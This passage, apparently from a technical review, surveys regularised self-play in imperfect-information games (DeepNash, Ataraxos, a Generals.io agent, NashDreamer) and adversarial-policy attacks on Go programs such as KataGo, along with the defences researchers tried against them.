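Rudolph and colleagues say that their experiments unambiguously support the hypothesis but do not establish it. Four of their five games are similar, and the ranking of the algorithms varied even among these. They tested only one variant each of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, although dozens exist. Their hyperparameter search started from default values and changed each by at most a few powers of two, so it could have missed good values further away. Preliminary experiments also suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps.

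*Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026), which studies takeover auctions, provides some support outside these five games. In a version with about 6,655 states, PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007, PPO averaged 0.031 with large differences between seeds, and NFSP was still at 1.16 after its full budget of 300,000 episodes. These scores are for the average of the policies from the end of training, so they do not show that the last iterate was equally good.

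R-NaD's result is harder to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' case for moving references, because R-NaD updates its reference policy yet usually did worse than methods that keep a uniform one.

One explanation is that the bias from a fixed reference was not yet the main source of error. The theory describes the point where training converges, which these runs had not reached. In the running example, a temperature of 0.1 leaves an exploitability of 0.016, about a tenth of MMD's in the two board games. The bias may be larger in longer games, where it can accumulate over several moves, but errors from short training and noisy gradients could easily have exceeded it. If so, the advantage of a moving reference would appear mainly in longer runs.

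R-NaD may also have rarely updated its reference under these settings. The default interval between reference updates was 50,000, taken from a Leduc poker example. If this counts training updates, a run ends before the reference first changes, because even at one update per 256 steps (the default batch size) it has time for only about 39,000 updates. The search varied the interval and the batch size by up to a factor of eight in either direction, so some runs probably did replace the reference, but others would in effect have tested a fixed one.

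The later comparison by Maidment and colleagues tests the choice of reference more directly, because their moving-average method and the methods it is compared with all build on PPO. The moving reference helped most in games with many useless actions. Most legal moves in Rudolph and colleagues' games are at least plausible, so a uniform reference does less harm there.

### Reducing the noise in policy gradients

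Another 2026 result improves on these baselines without changing the reference policy. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the remaining error to the way PPO estimates advantages. It adds up the surprises that follow an action, each defined as

δ = reward + V(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected payoff from state s and s′ is the next state. During training, the network that estimates V can see both players' hidden information. In matching pennies, heads and tails are equally good for a player who cannot see the other coin, but a network that sees both coins knows that one wins and the other loses. The player's own random choice therefore produces a surprise, even when V is exact. If that choice comes late in a longer game, it adds noise to the estimates for all earlier actions.

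In most single-agent tasks this noise fades as the policy becomes deterministic, but it persists at an equilibrium that requires randomising. Fan and Farina replace V(s) in the last term with Q(s, a), the value of the action the player actually took. An exact Q removes this noise, and an approximate one still reduces the total error if it is accurate enough. Their method keeps PPO's clipped updates. In mid-sized games where they could compute exploitability exactly, it was more than 15% lower than for tuned baselines, including MMD and PPG. This supports the policy gradient hypothesis more than it challenges it, since the improved method is itself a policy gradient method.

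### Learning inside a model of the game

NashDreamer, the system of Holeček and Lisý, is designed to reduce the number of real games an agent has to play. It learns a model of the game from recorded play, then trains the policies mostly on games the model generates. The model must be given both players' actions, because otherwise it cannot distinguish the rules of the game from the habits of the current opponent. The policies still use only what each player is allowed to know. Any policy gradient method can train the policies inside the model, and Holeček and Lisý tried both R-NaD and MMD.

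In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where exploitability was measured exactly, NashDreamer with R-NaD matched the final result of ordinary R-NaD using about a quarter as many real interactions. It also learned faster in five-card Goofspiel, a bidding card game, but ended at about the same level.

In Leduc poker, the default version did worse than R-NaD alone because the model lost track of which cards the players held. Its training objective penalises information that the model could not have predicted, such as a random deal. If the cards make up only a small part of what the model has to reconstruct, it can achieve a lower loss by blurring them together than by distinguishing them. Weakening the penalty brought performance back to roughly the level of R-NaD with a replay buffer, which reuses old games, but the model still sometimes dealt both players the same card.

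Thirteen-card Goofspiel and Battleship were too large for exact measurement, so Holeček and Lisý trained ten PPO attackers for each seat, each for 3,000 gradient steps. They tested each attacker over 100,000 games and kept the best result for each seat. The table gives the averages over ten training seeds at the end of training, halved to match the definition of exploitability used here.

| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship |
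|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| NashDreamer with MMD | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| R-NaD | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| R-NaD with replay buffer | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| NashDreamer with R-NaD | 0.08 | 0.58 |

The learned model helped R-NaD in Goofspiel and MMD in Battleship, but made little difference in the other two cases. The Goofspiel figures also vary widely between seeds, with two standard deviations equal to 0.15 for R-NaD and 0.07 for NashDreamer with R-NaD.

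R-NaD's exploitability in Goofspiel is half that of MMD, whereas MMD usually does better than R-NaD in Rudolph and colleagues' games. The Goofspiel result is some evidence for moving references, but MMD used the same generic setting in every game, and the policy gradient hypothesis is about methods tuned for each game. Holeček and Lisý say that NashDreamer is not meant to replace well-tuned policy gradient methods where simulated games are plentiful.

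The figures in the table are all lower bounds, and giving every agent's attackers the same budget does not make the bounds equally tight. An agent whose weaknesses are harder to learn will look safer than one whose weaknesses are obvious, even if it is more exploitable. Holeček and Lisý still trust these figures more than matches between agents. In Goofspiel, NashDreamer showed no advantage over its rivals in direct play, even though the attackers found much less to exploit in the R-NaD version.

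*Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) evaluates its method only by head-to-head play in games too large for exploitability to be computed exactly. The method, which searches ahead with a learned model during play, beat R-NaD in every large game tested, over more than 100,000 matches. These wins show that the R-NaD agents were exploitable, but they give no upper bound on how much a trained attacker could win against the new method.

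## Regularised self-play in Stratego and other large games

In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each, then take turns moving them and try to capture the opponent's flag. Each player sees where the opposing pieces stand, but usually learns what a piece is only when it fights. Regularised self-play has produced an agent that beats the best human players. Nobody can compute such an agent's exploitability exactly, so most of the evidence about its strength comes from matches.

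### Hidden pieces and long games

Each Stratego player can deploy their pieces in about 1.4 × 10³³ ways (40! divided by the number of ways to swap identical pieces). Perolat and colleagues give 10⁶⁶ for each player, but that is the number of combined deployments for both. A Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands. The search methods that beat professional poker players need more computation as the number of possible hands or deployments grows, which rules them out in Stratego.

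Stratego games also often last hundreds of moves, and the only reward is the result at the end, so it is hard to work out which moves mattered. A strong player must randomise too. For example, experts recommend occasionally leaving the flag without bombs around it, because opponents could otherwise find it by looking for the bombs.

### How DeepNash learns

DeepNash, which DeepMind presented in 2022, learned Stratego from scratch with Regularised Nash Dynamics. Its network has four outputs. One estimates the value of the position, and the other three choose where to deploy the next piece, which piece to move and where to move it.

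Each learning step uses 768 complete self-play games. The program first adjusts the reward for every move by the penalty for departing from the reference policy. It then works backward from the end of the game to estimate what each move was worth, including all later penalties. The program calculates the immediate penalty exactly for every legal move, because it has access to both the current and the reference policy, but it can estimate the rest of the payoff only for the move the player made.

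Finally, DeepNash raises the scores of moves with high estimated values and lowers the others. A softmax turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. The temperature stayed at 0.2 throughout, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. DeepNash replaced its reference every 10,000 steps at first and every 100,000 later, for a total of about 160 references over 7.21 million steps.

### Removing unlikely mistakes

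A softmax gives every legal move some probability, even a very bad one. DeepNash's learning rule also blocks updates that would take a logit outside the range from −2 to 2. Two moves at opposite ends of that range differ in probability by a factor of only about 55.

An agent that blunders on 0.1% of its turns has a 39% chance of blundering at least once in 500 turns. Perolat and colleagues point out that an opponent can exploit this by avoiding fights and making harmless moves until the agent blunders.

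DeepNash filters out unlikely moves to avoid rare mistakes. The filter removes every move with a probability below 3% and rescales the rest. Then, starting with the most likely move, it rounds each probability up to a multiple of 1/16 until the total reaches one. For example, if four moves have probabilities of 55%, 30%, 13% and 2%, the filter removes the last, raises the first two to 9/16 and 5/16, and gives the third the remaining 2/16. In a fine-tuning phase, DeepNash used a similar filter when estimating values, so the network learned what positions are worth when neither player makes these rare mistakes. However, the filter cannot distinguish a blunder from a bluff that an equilibrium policy would use 2% of the time, so it could also make the agent more predictable.

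DeepNash applies several further rules during play. It looks two moves ahead and rejects a move if even the best case is clearly worse than the current position. This check affected fewer than 1.5% of turns in the online matches. DeepNash also tracks attacks that the opponent declined to make. If a piece could have attacked a known Marshal, the highest-ranked piece, and did not, DeepNash assumes that it is not the Spy, the only piece that can capture a Marshal by attacking it. An opponent who knew this rule could hold the Spy back to mislead the agent.

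Neither of these rules significantly improved DeepNash's results against a copy of itself without them. Perolat and colleagues added them because people, including Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who tested successive versions, had found mistakes. Matches between copies of the agent had evidently not exposed weaknesses that a skilled person could find.

### DeepNash's results

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon and placed third in the platform's 2022 and all-time rankings. It won at least 97% of its games against eight existing Stratego programs. Some of its losses were to a program that attacked early with a high-ranking piece, a gamble that usually fails. Perolat and colleagues note that even an exact equilibrium policy might lose such games occasionally.

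Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, question how much the Gravon results show. By 2022 most players had moved to other sites, and DeepNash's opponents were far below the top human level. They also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. Its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

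### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, the first program to beat a top human Stratego player in a long match. A setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, and a separate move network plays the game. Both train on the same self-play games, because the setup network supplies the starting positions and learns from the results which setups work.

DeepNash updates its reference policy at a fixed temperature, whereas Ataraxos lowers the temperature and keeps its references fixed. Ataraxos's setup network receives an entropy bonus, and its move network receives a KL penalty for departing from a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. The coefficients start at 0.1 for setups and 0.05 for moves, and both fall as t^(−0.3), where t is the number of training iterations. After about 42,000 iterations, they are roughly 1/24 of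 their starting values.

Sokota and colleagues also reduce step sizes during training. They combine PPO's clipping with a KL penalty toward the policy that generated the games, a limit on gradient size and a learning rate that falls by a factor of 20 for the move network. In their tests, the agent remained underdeveloped if regularisation was lowered too slowly. Lowering it too fast brought quick gains, but the policy then became too predictable to keep learning and was often easy to exploit.

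The rough calculation for annealed magnetic mirror descent suggests that learning keeps up with the falling temperature if the temperature falls more slowly than t^(−1/2), as it does in Ataraxos's schedule. But the calculation assumes exact payoffs and a step size proportional to the temperature, and Ataraxos has neither. In matches among 22 versions saved during training, with at least 2,000 games per pair, later versions generally beat earlier ones, which is a different kind of evidence against cycling.

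### Search with hidden pieces

Before each move, Ataraxos uses a third network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. This belief network learned from self-play games, where the true pieces are known. The program samples possible arrangements and plays out each legal move 40 moves deep, with the move network choosing for both sides. It averages the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value q(a) for each move, and then plays from the policy

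π(a) ∝ [exp(q(a)) × ρ(a)^0.002 × π₀(a)^0.02]^(1/0.022)

where π₀ is the move network's policy and ρ is the fixed reference. This is one step of magnetic mirror descent, applied only to the current position. If both π₀ and ρ consider two moves equally likely, a value difference of 0.05 makes the better one about ten times as likely. The search took 1.26 seconds per move on one GPU.

Search raised the agent's Elo rating, a measure of strength based on match results, from 2,095 to 2,218. When Sokota and colleagues removed the pull toward π₀, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the move network alone. They attribute this to search overfitting to peculiarities of the move network. Ataraxos searches as if its opponent were a copy of itself, so a nearly exact best response to that copy can be a poor choice against other opponents.

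### Cost and match record

Training Ataraxos took 16 GPUs for a week, plus 4 GPUs for four days to train its belief network, and cost less than $8,000 in total. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. DeepNash also needed about 5.5 billion self-play games, compared with 163 million for Ataraxos, so faster hardware accounts for only part of the saving. The two systems differ in too many other ways for a comparison to establish whether lowering the temperature works better than moving the reference. Sokota and colleagues asked for a match between the two systems, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

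Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had time and reason to search for weaknesses, because the match was spread over three weeks, he knew the program would not adapt to him, and he earned a bonus for each win or draw. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 World Championship.

Sokota and colleagues also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, which uses 8 pieces per player. Without search, it won 50-game matches against three of the four top-ranked players. The closest was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. He then played 50 more games against a version with search and the same setup policy, and lost by a wider margin. Search improved the agent's results by more than whatever he had learned from the first match improved his.

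### Plain policy-gradient self-play in Generals.io

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand their territory, build armies and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only their own cells and the neighbouring ones. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for the game with PPO and an entropy bonus. The agent always played against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. To make early wins possible, the researchers started training with the two bases close together and gradually moved them apart.

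After a week of training on four GPUs, the agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public two-player ladder. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games in that period. Including some later games, it won 189 and lost 67 against one of the two highest-rated humans, and won 32 and lost 18 against the other.

"Plain" here means without a pool of past opponents or a separate equilibrium solver, though the entropy bonus still regularises the agent. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a project write-up, relies on PPO's resemblance to magnetic mirror descent and treats the two as practically the same. In their paper, Straka and colleagues claim only that adding a KL penalty toward the previous policy would turn their method into magnetic mirror descent. They left the penalty out because training was stable without it.

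An earlier agent from the same project reached the top 100 on the ladder by attacking almost constantly, but players who knew how to defend and build a lasting advantage could beat it.

### Averaged parameters

Straka and colleagues deployed an exponential moving average of the network's parameters instead of the latest ones. The last 1,000 training iterations make up about 63% of the average's weight. They compared the two versions every 1,000 iterations in three large runs, playing 500 games per comparison. The average did worse at first because it still included much of the untrained parameters. From iteration 4,000 onward it was ahead in every comparison, by 65 Elo points on average. By iteration 39,000 the lead had fallen to 32 points, equivalent to a score of about 55% against the latest parameters.

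Ataraxos also uses averaged parameters. In three test runs, the averaged parameters performed as well as or better than the latest ones against a fixed opponent, and their results varied less between runs.

Straka and colleagues suggest that the average should hold up against a wider range of opponents because it retains responses to strategies that the latest policy no longer meets in self-play. This would resemble how averaging cancels out cycling, but the theorem behind that effect covers average policies, not averaged parameters. The average may also just smooth out noise from individual updates. If the updates became smaller during training, this smoothing could explain a shrinking lead, but smaller updates would also reduce cycling.

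The matches show that the latest parameters were not at equilibrium. The averaged version scored 55% against them, which means it gained about 0.09 per game when a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so their exploitability was at least about 0.09, up to sampling error. The averaged version could have been just as exploitable by some other opponent. To test that, researchers would have to train separate attackers against each version with the same budget. Maidment and colleagues' evidence that averaging reduces exploitability comes only from small games.

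### From victories to worst-case robustness

Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, DeepMind's announcement of DeepNash, that the agent's play converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit. They present its ranking among human players as a sign of this. However, the convergence theorem does not cover the neural network version, and a high ranking does not measure how far the agent is from equilibrium.

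For several of the matches, the table gives the opponent's average payoff, which is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability if we ignore any imbalance between seats.

| Agent | Opponent | Wins–losses–draws | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash | 2023 championship players | 19–9 | −0.36 |
| Ataraxos | Niemeijer | 15–1–4 | −0.70 |
| Ataraxos | 2025 championship attendees | 38–2–0 | −0.90 |
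| Ataraxos, Barrage, no search | Niemeijer | 26–21–3 | −0.10 |
| Ataraxos, Barrage, with search | Niemeijer | 31–14–5 | −0.34 |
| Generals.io agent | Top-rated humans | 221–85 | −0.44 |

All of these payoffs are negative, and exploitability is never below zero, so the matches give no useful bound on exploitability. They also can't be used to rank the agents by robustness, because Ataraxos's larger margins could mean that it has fewer weaknesses or only that it makes better use of human mistakes.

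The match against Niemeijer is still better evidence than the Gravon games. It lowers the chance that Ataraxos has a weakness an expert could find and use repeatedly within 20 games. However, a trained attacker could play millions of games and try strategies no person would consider. Such attackers have beaten KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human.

None of the main papers on DeepNash, Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent reports training an attacker against the finished agent. It is unclear whether anyone outside the three teams has tried. Finding best responses during training takes too much computation in Stratego, but researchers could still freeze the finished agent and train an attacker to approximate a best response to it, as they have done in other large games.

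Training an attacker against Ataraxos with search would take a lot of compute. Ataraxos's self-play games average about 1,280 moves, or 640 per player. At 1.26 seconds per move, its moves alone would take about 224,000 GPU-hours over a million games of that length, roughly 70 times what its own training took. Without search, the move network needs only about 0.004 seconds per move, which reduces the total to about 700 GPU-hours. It would be more practical to train the attacker against the move network alone and then test it against the full program in a few hundred games. If the attack also worked there, it would give a meaningful lower bound on Ataraxos's exploitability, but if it failed, a different attack might still succeed.

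## Trained attackers against Go programs, and the defences tried

Researchers have trained attackers against finished self-play agents, though apparently never against one that plays Stratego. These attackers, called adversarial policies, play by the ordinary rules and are often poor players in general. In Go, attackers kept finding ways to beat KataGo even after its developer and others tried to fix its weaknesses.

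### Robots that lose to a fallen opponent

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019) attacked agents that control simulated robots in four contests. In one of them, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An earlier project had trained the agents by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of themselves, for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. They could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its network.

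The ordinary blocker won 47% of its games against the runner. The trained attacker won 86% while staying on the ground in contorted positions. The runner could easily have gone past it but failed to reach the line.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. This "masked" runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it won 99% of its games against the attacker. The attacker had therefore won by influencing what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

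Unfamiliar behaviour alone did not reliably beat the networks. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo contests, but 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. The networks handled most strange observations well, so the attacker had to search for the ones they handled badly.

The attack also had limits. In humanoid sumo, where a robot loses as soon as it falls, the attackers knelt in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle them, but the attackers did worse than ordinary opponents against the other two victims. Four-legged robots, which have fewer joints for an opponent to observe, were harder to attack than humanoids.

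Retraining the runner against the attacker stopped that attacker. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new attacker that won by physically interfering with it. None of these agents played at human level, so a much stronger agent might still have no such weakness.

### The attack on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested that possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to examine possible continuations. The steps of this search are called visits. KataGo learns by playing itself and training the network to imitate the results of the search. Without search it plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits per move it is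 much stronger than the best humans.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access. KataGo stayed fixed while the attackers trained.

Wang and colleagues trained the attacker with a method similar to KataGo's, but changed the search. An ordinary self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves, whereas the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. Because a new network loses every game against a strong opponent, they started the attacker against an early version of KataGo, moved to later versions as it began to win, and then gradually increased KataGo's search.

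The first successful attacker took 20 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

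The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, and after 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training compute, the new attacker learned a different strategy. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker got KataGo to form a large group in a closed loop around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the loop and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

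This "cyclic" attack didn't depend on the patch. Against the original, unpatched KataGo it achieved the following results.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the attacker plays both colours equally often, its 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. More search lowers the attacker's win rate, but KataGo still lost most of its games with ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

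The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is not a strong Go player. *Human games*, a page of game records from the same project, describes how a novice on the research team beat the attacker convincingly. The attacker's wins therefore suggest a specific weakness in KataGo, whereas a stronger Go program could beat KataGo without revealing one.

### Transfer to other programs and to human players

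Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. Its chances were low because it had learned to predict KataGo's moves, and these programs choose moves differently.

People transferred the strategy much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that another person ran on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players later used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

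Finbarr Timbers and colleagues independently attacked a replica of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. Wang and colleagues report that this attack won 90% of games when the victim did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The weakness is therefore not specific to KataGo, although all these programs learned in a similar way.

### Why self-play missed the weakness

Both players in Go see the whole board, so an optimal player never has to randomise, and the main difficulty in the running example need not arise. Training can still cycle if version A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But KataGo's failure seems to come mostly from positions that almost never came up in training.

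Suppose a certain kind of position comes up in one self-play game in a million, and the agent always loses from it when it should win. Correcting the mistake would improve its average self-play result by at most two millionths of a point per game, which is too little to detect in the noise of training. Exploitability, however, is measured against an opponent who seeks out such mistakes, and if that opponent can force the position in every game, the agent loses every game.

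The network has to extrapolate from familiar positions to ones it has rarely seen. It usually does this well, as the robots did with opponents that moved at random, but not with cyclic groups. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed or broke the loop. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Training on cyclic positions changed the activity of those channels, which suggests that they play a part in the mistake.

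Regularisation addresses a different problem, which is that policies can cycle during training. Its convergence theorems assume that the learner receives payoff information in every situation and updates its policy there. Regularising toward a uniform policy keeps every legal move possible, so self-play would in principle reach every position eventually, but this could take far too long. If an attack needs ten moves that the policy plays 1% of the time each, self-play produces that sequence about once in 10²⁰ games, whereas DeepNash played about 5.5 billion. An exact equilibrium policy would have neither problem.

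KataGo's training history gives some evidence against cycling as the explanation. A weakness caused by cycling should tend to disappear and return. The cyclic attack, trained against the latest network, also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, so the weakness had probably been there for most of the run. However, the attack did not work well against a much earlier version, and attacks on that early version did not carry over to later ones, so some of KataGo's weaknesses evidently do change during training.

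### Training on hand-built positions

One defence is to give the program the experience it may lack. In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more variants. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won almost half of its games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

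Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They wanted a program that avoids blunders a human would not make, and they wanted training an attacker against it to take a lot of compute. They also hoped the program could overcome its remaining weaknesses by searching more.

The KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024 had received more than twice as much of the special training as the May 2023 network. The original attacker never won against the defended program, but fine-tuning it with 8% of the compute spent on the defence raised its win rate to as much as 92%. Its new winning strategy differed only slightly from the original.

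Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not involve cyclic groups, by training an attacker with 6% of the victim's compute. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, which lets the attacker revive a group that had seemed lost. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids, so missing information about the rules can't explain the mistake.

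In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and a new cyclic attack to the training data. Tseng and colleagues later trained another cyclic attacker, which won most of its games against the May 2024 network even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-built positions cover only the attacks that people have already noticed. Tseng and colleagues therefore also tried nine rounds of iterated adversarial training, which alternates between training a new attacker against the current victim and training the victim against that attacker. The victim played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to keep its general strength.

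Each new victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, but rarely all of them, even though these attackers are weak players. The ninth and final attacker then beat the final victim in 90% of games in the best case and 42% at 65,536 visits. Training all the attackers up to that point had taken 26% of the victim's total compute.

Another attacker, trained as an independent check without any of the intermediate victims, won 81% of games at 512 visits using less than 5% of the victim's compute. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack on undefended KataGo had remained effective at higher levels of search. The defence therefore made the program harder to beat, provided it had time to search.

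Victims generally beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, and attackers generally beat all earlier victims, so the sequence also did not go in circles. The victims' training data still contained games from every round, which probably helped them keep beating earlier attackers. However, the attackers kept finding new versions of the cyclic attack, with a different size, location or arrangement of stones inside the loop. These differences hardly matter to a person, but the network seems to have learned each variant more or less separately instead of learning the general idea.

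### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other affected programs all used convolutional networks, which analyse small local patches of the board and combine the results. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, a method that would fail on large loops. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

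Training the program took 563 GPU-days. It was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computation, but it was estimated to reach the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

Convolutional networks are therefore not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that only plays an equally strong copy of itself has little reason to explore unusual positions. Their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a more general weakness of deep learning, since every program they tested learned by self-play.

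The table compares the attackers trained against each defended program.

| Defended program | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, new variant | 65,536 | 56% |
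| After nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, independent attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, independent attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project by FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran it. The table does not rank the defences, because the attackers differed in starting point and amount of training. For example, the May 2024 network did worse at 65,536 visits than the December 2023 network, but it faced a different attacker, so the result doesn't show that further training weakened it.

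Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes much less compute than finding it. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the victims. They conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find new attacks using less compute.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, presents MADRID, a method that searches for game situations in which an agent fails. It doesn't train an attacker, which makes it much faster than methods that do. The situations it finds could serve as training positions, but they don't show that the agent is exploitable unless an opponent can bring them about from the start of a game.

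### Populations of opponents

Self-play could also gain variety from the start if the agent trained against many different opponents, as in PSRO. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested a simpler version, in which one main agent trains against a fixed number of opponents that differ only in their random starting weights. Each opponent also keeps learning, for as many steps as the main agent.

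Czempin and Gleave used two small games. In one of them, Laser Tag, two players on a grid try to hit each other with a light beam. Attackers needed on average fewer than 15 million steps to outperform agents trained by ordinary self-play for 25 million. They needed almost twice as many against agents trained with a population of 80 opponents. But this defence required about 80 times as much compute, and each increase in population size brought a smaller gain. Attackers that trained for longer eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against the self-play agents, attackers' average results fell after 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training became unstable, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that self-play had produced safer agents.

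In Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to infer it from the defender's movements. No attack succeeded until the researchers gave the players a channel for sending each other meaningless symbols. With at least 50 possible symbols, attackers could confuse the aggressor. This is a small-scale example of the problem in Go, because an optimal player would ignore the messages, but they add many inputs that the network may handle badly.

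Here, two opponents were enough to restore the agent's results under attack to about the level it had reached in ordinary self-play, and 16 gave no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, not on how many positions it has. If so, a population might be practical even in a large game with few strategies. Go probably has many, and the nine rounds of attacks suggest that even variations on one strategy can each require separate training.

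### PATROL and its proof

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, present what they call the first provable defence against adversarial policies in two-player games. Their method trains K pairs of policies. In each round, every policy trains with PPO against the opponent in the population that does best against it. At the end, the method selects the strongest policy for each player.

Their theorem states that, with suitable learning rates, this converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. They claim this holds even when the payoff is neither concave nor convex, meaning it can have several peaks and valleys as the policies change. If this were true, the theorem would cover most deep reinforcement learning.

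The proof tries to show that each step brings the policies closer to the equilibrium. Let x be the first player's current policy, x* its equilibrium policy, V its payoff against the chosen opponent, and g the gradient of V at x. A gradient step of size η changes the squared distance to x* by

2η g·(x − x*) + η²|g|²

To show that this change is negative, the proof uses the inequality

g·(x − x*) ≤ V(x) − V(x*)

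This is true when V is concave but can fail when V has several peaks. If x is at a low peak and V(x*) is higher, the gradient at x is zero, so the inequality would require 0 ≤ V(x) − V(x*), but the right side is negative. Guo and colleagues derive the inequality from one about the policy after the next step, which does not involve x*. The proof therefore relies on a property that they say the theorem does not require.

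The proof also assumes that the population is large enough to contain a true best response to each policy, but the experiments use K = 2. In the running example, suppose the two pairs are p = 0.6 with q = 0.5, and p = 0.5 with q = 0.6. The row player does best with a high p against either column policy, and the column player does best with a low q against either row policy, so each policy in the first pair is the other's strongest opponent in the population. The proof's measure of distance from equilibrium is therefore zero for this pair, even though the pair's exploitability is 0.35. The method would keep training these policies, but the proof no longer shows that they are moving toward the equilibrium.

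The conditions on the learning rate are also a problem. The upper limit is proportional to the remaining gap, so it falls to zero as the policies approach equilibrium, but the lower limit depends on a term that the proof treats as a constant. Unless this term also shrinks, no learning rate satisfies both conditions near equilibrium.

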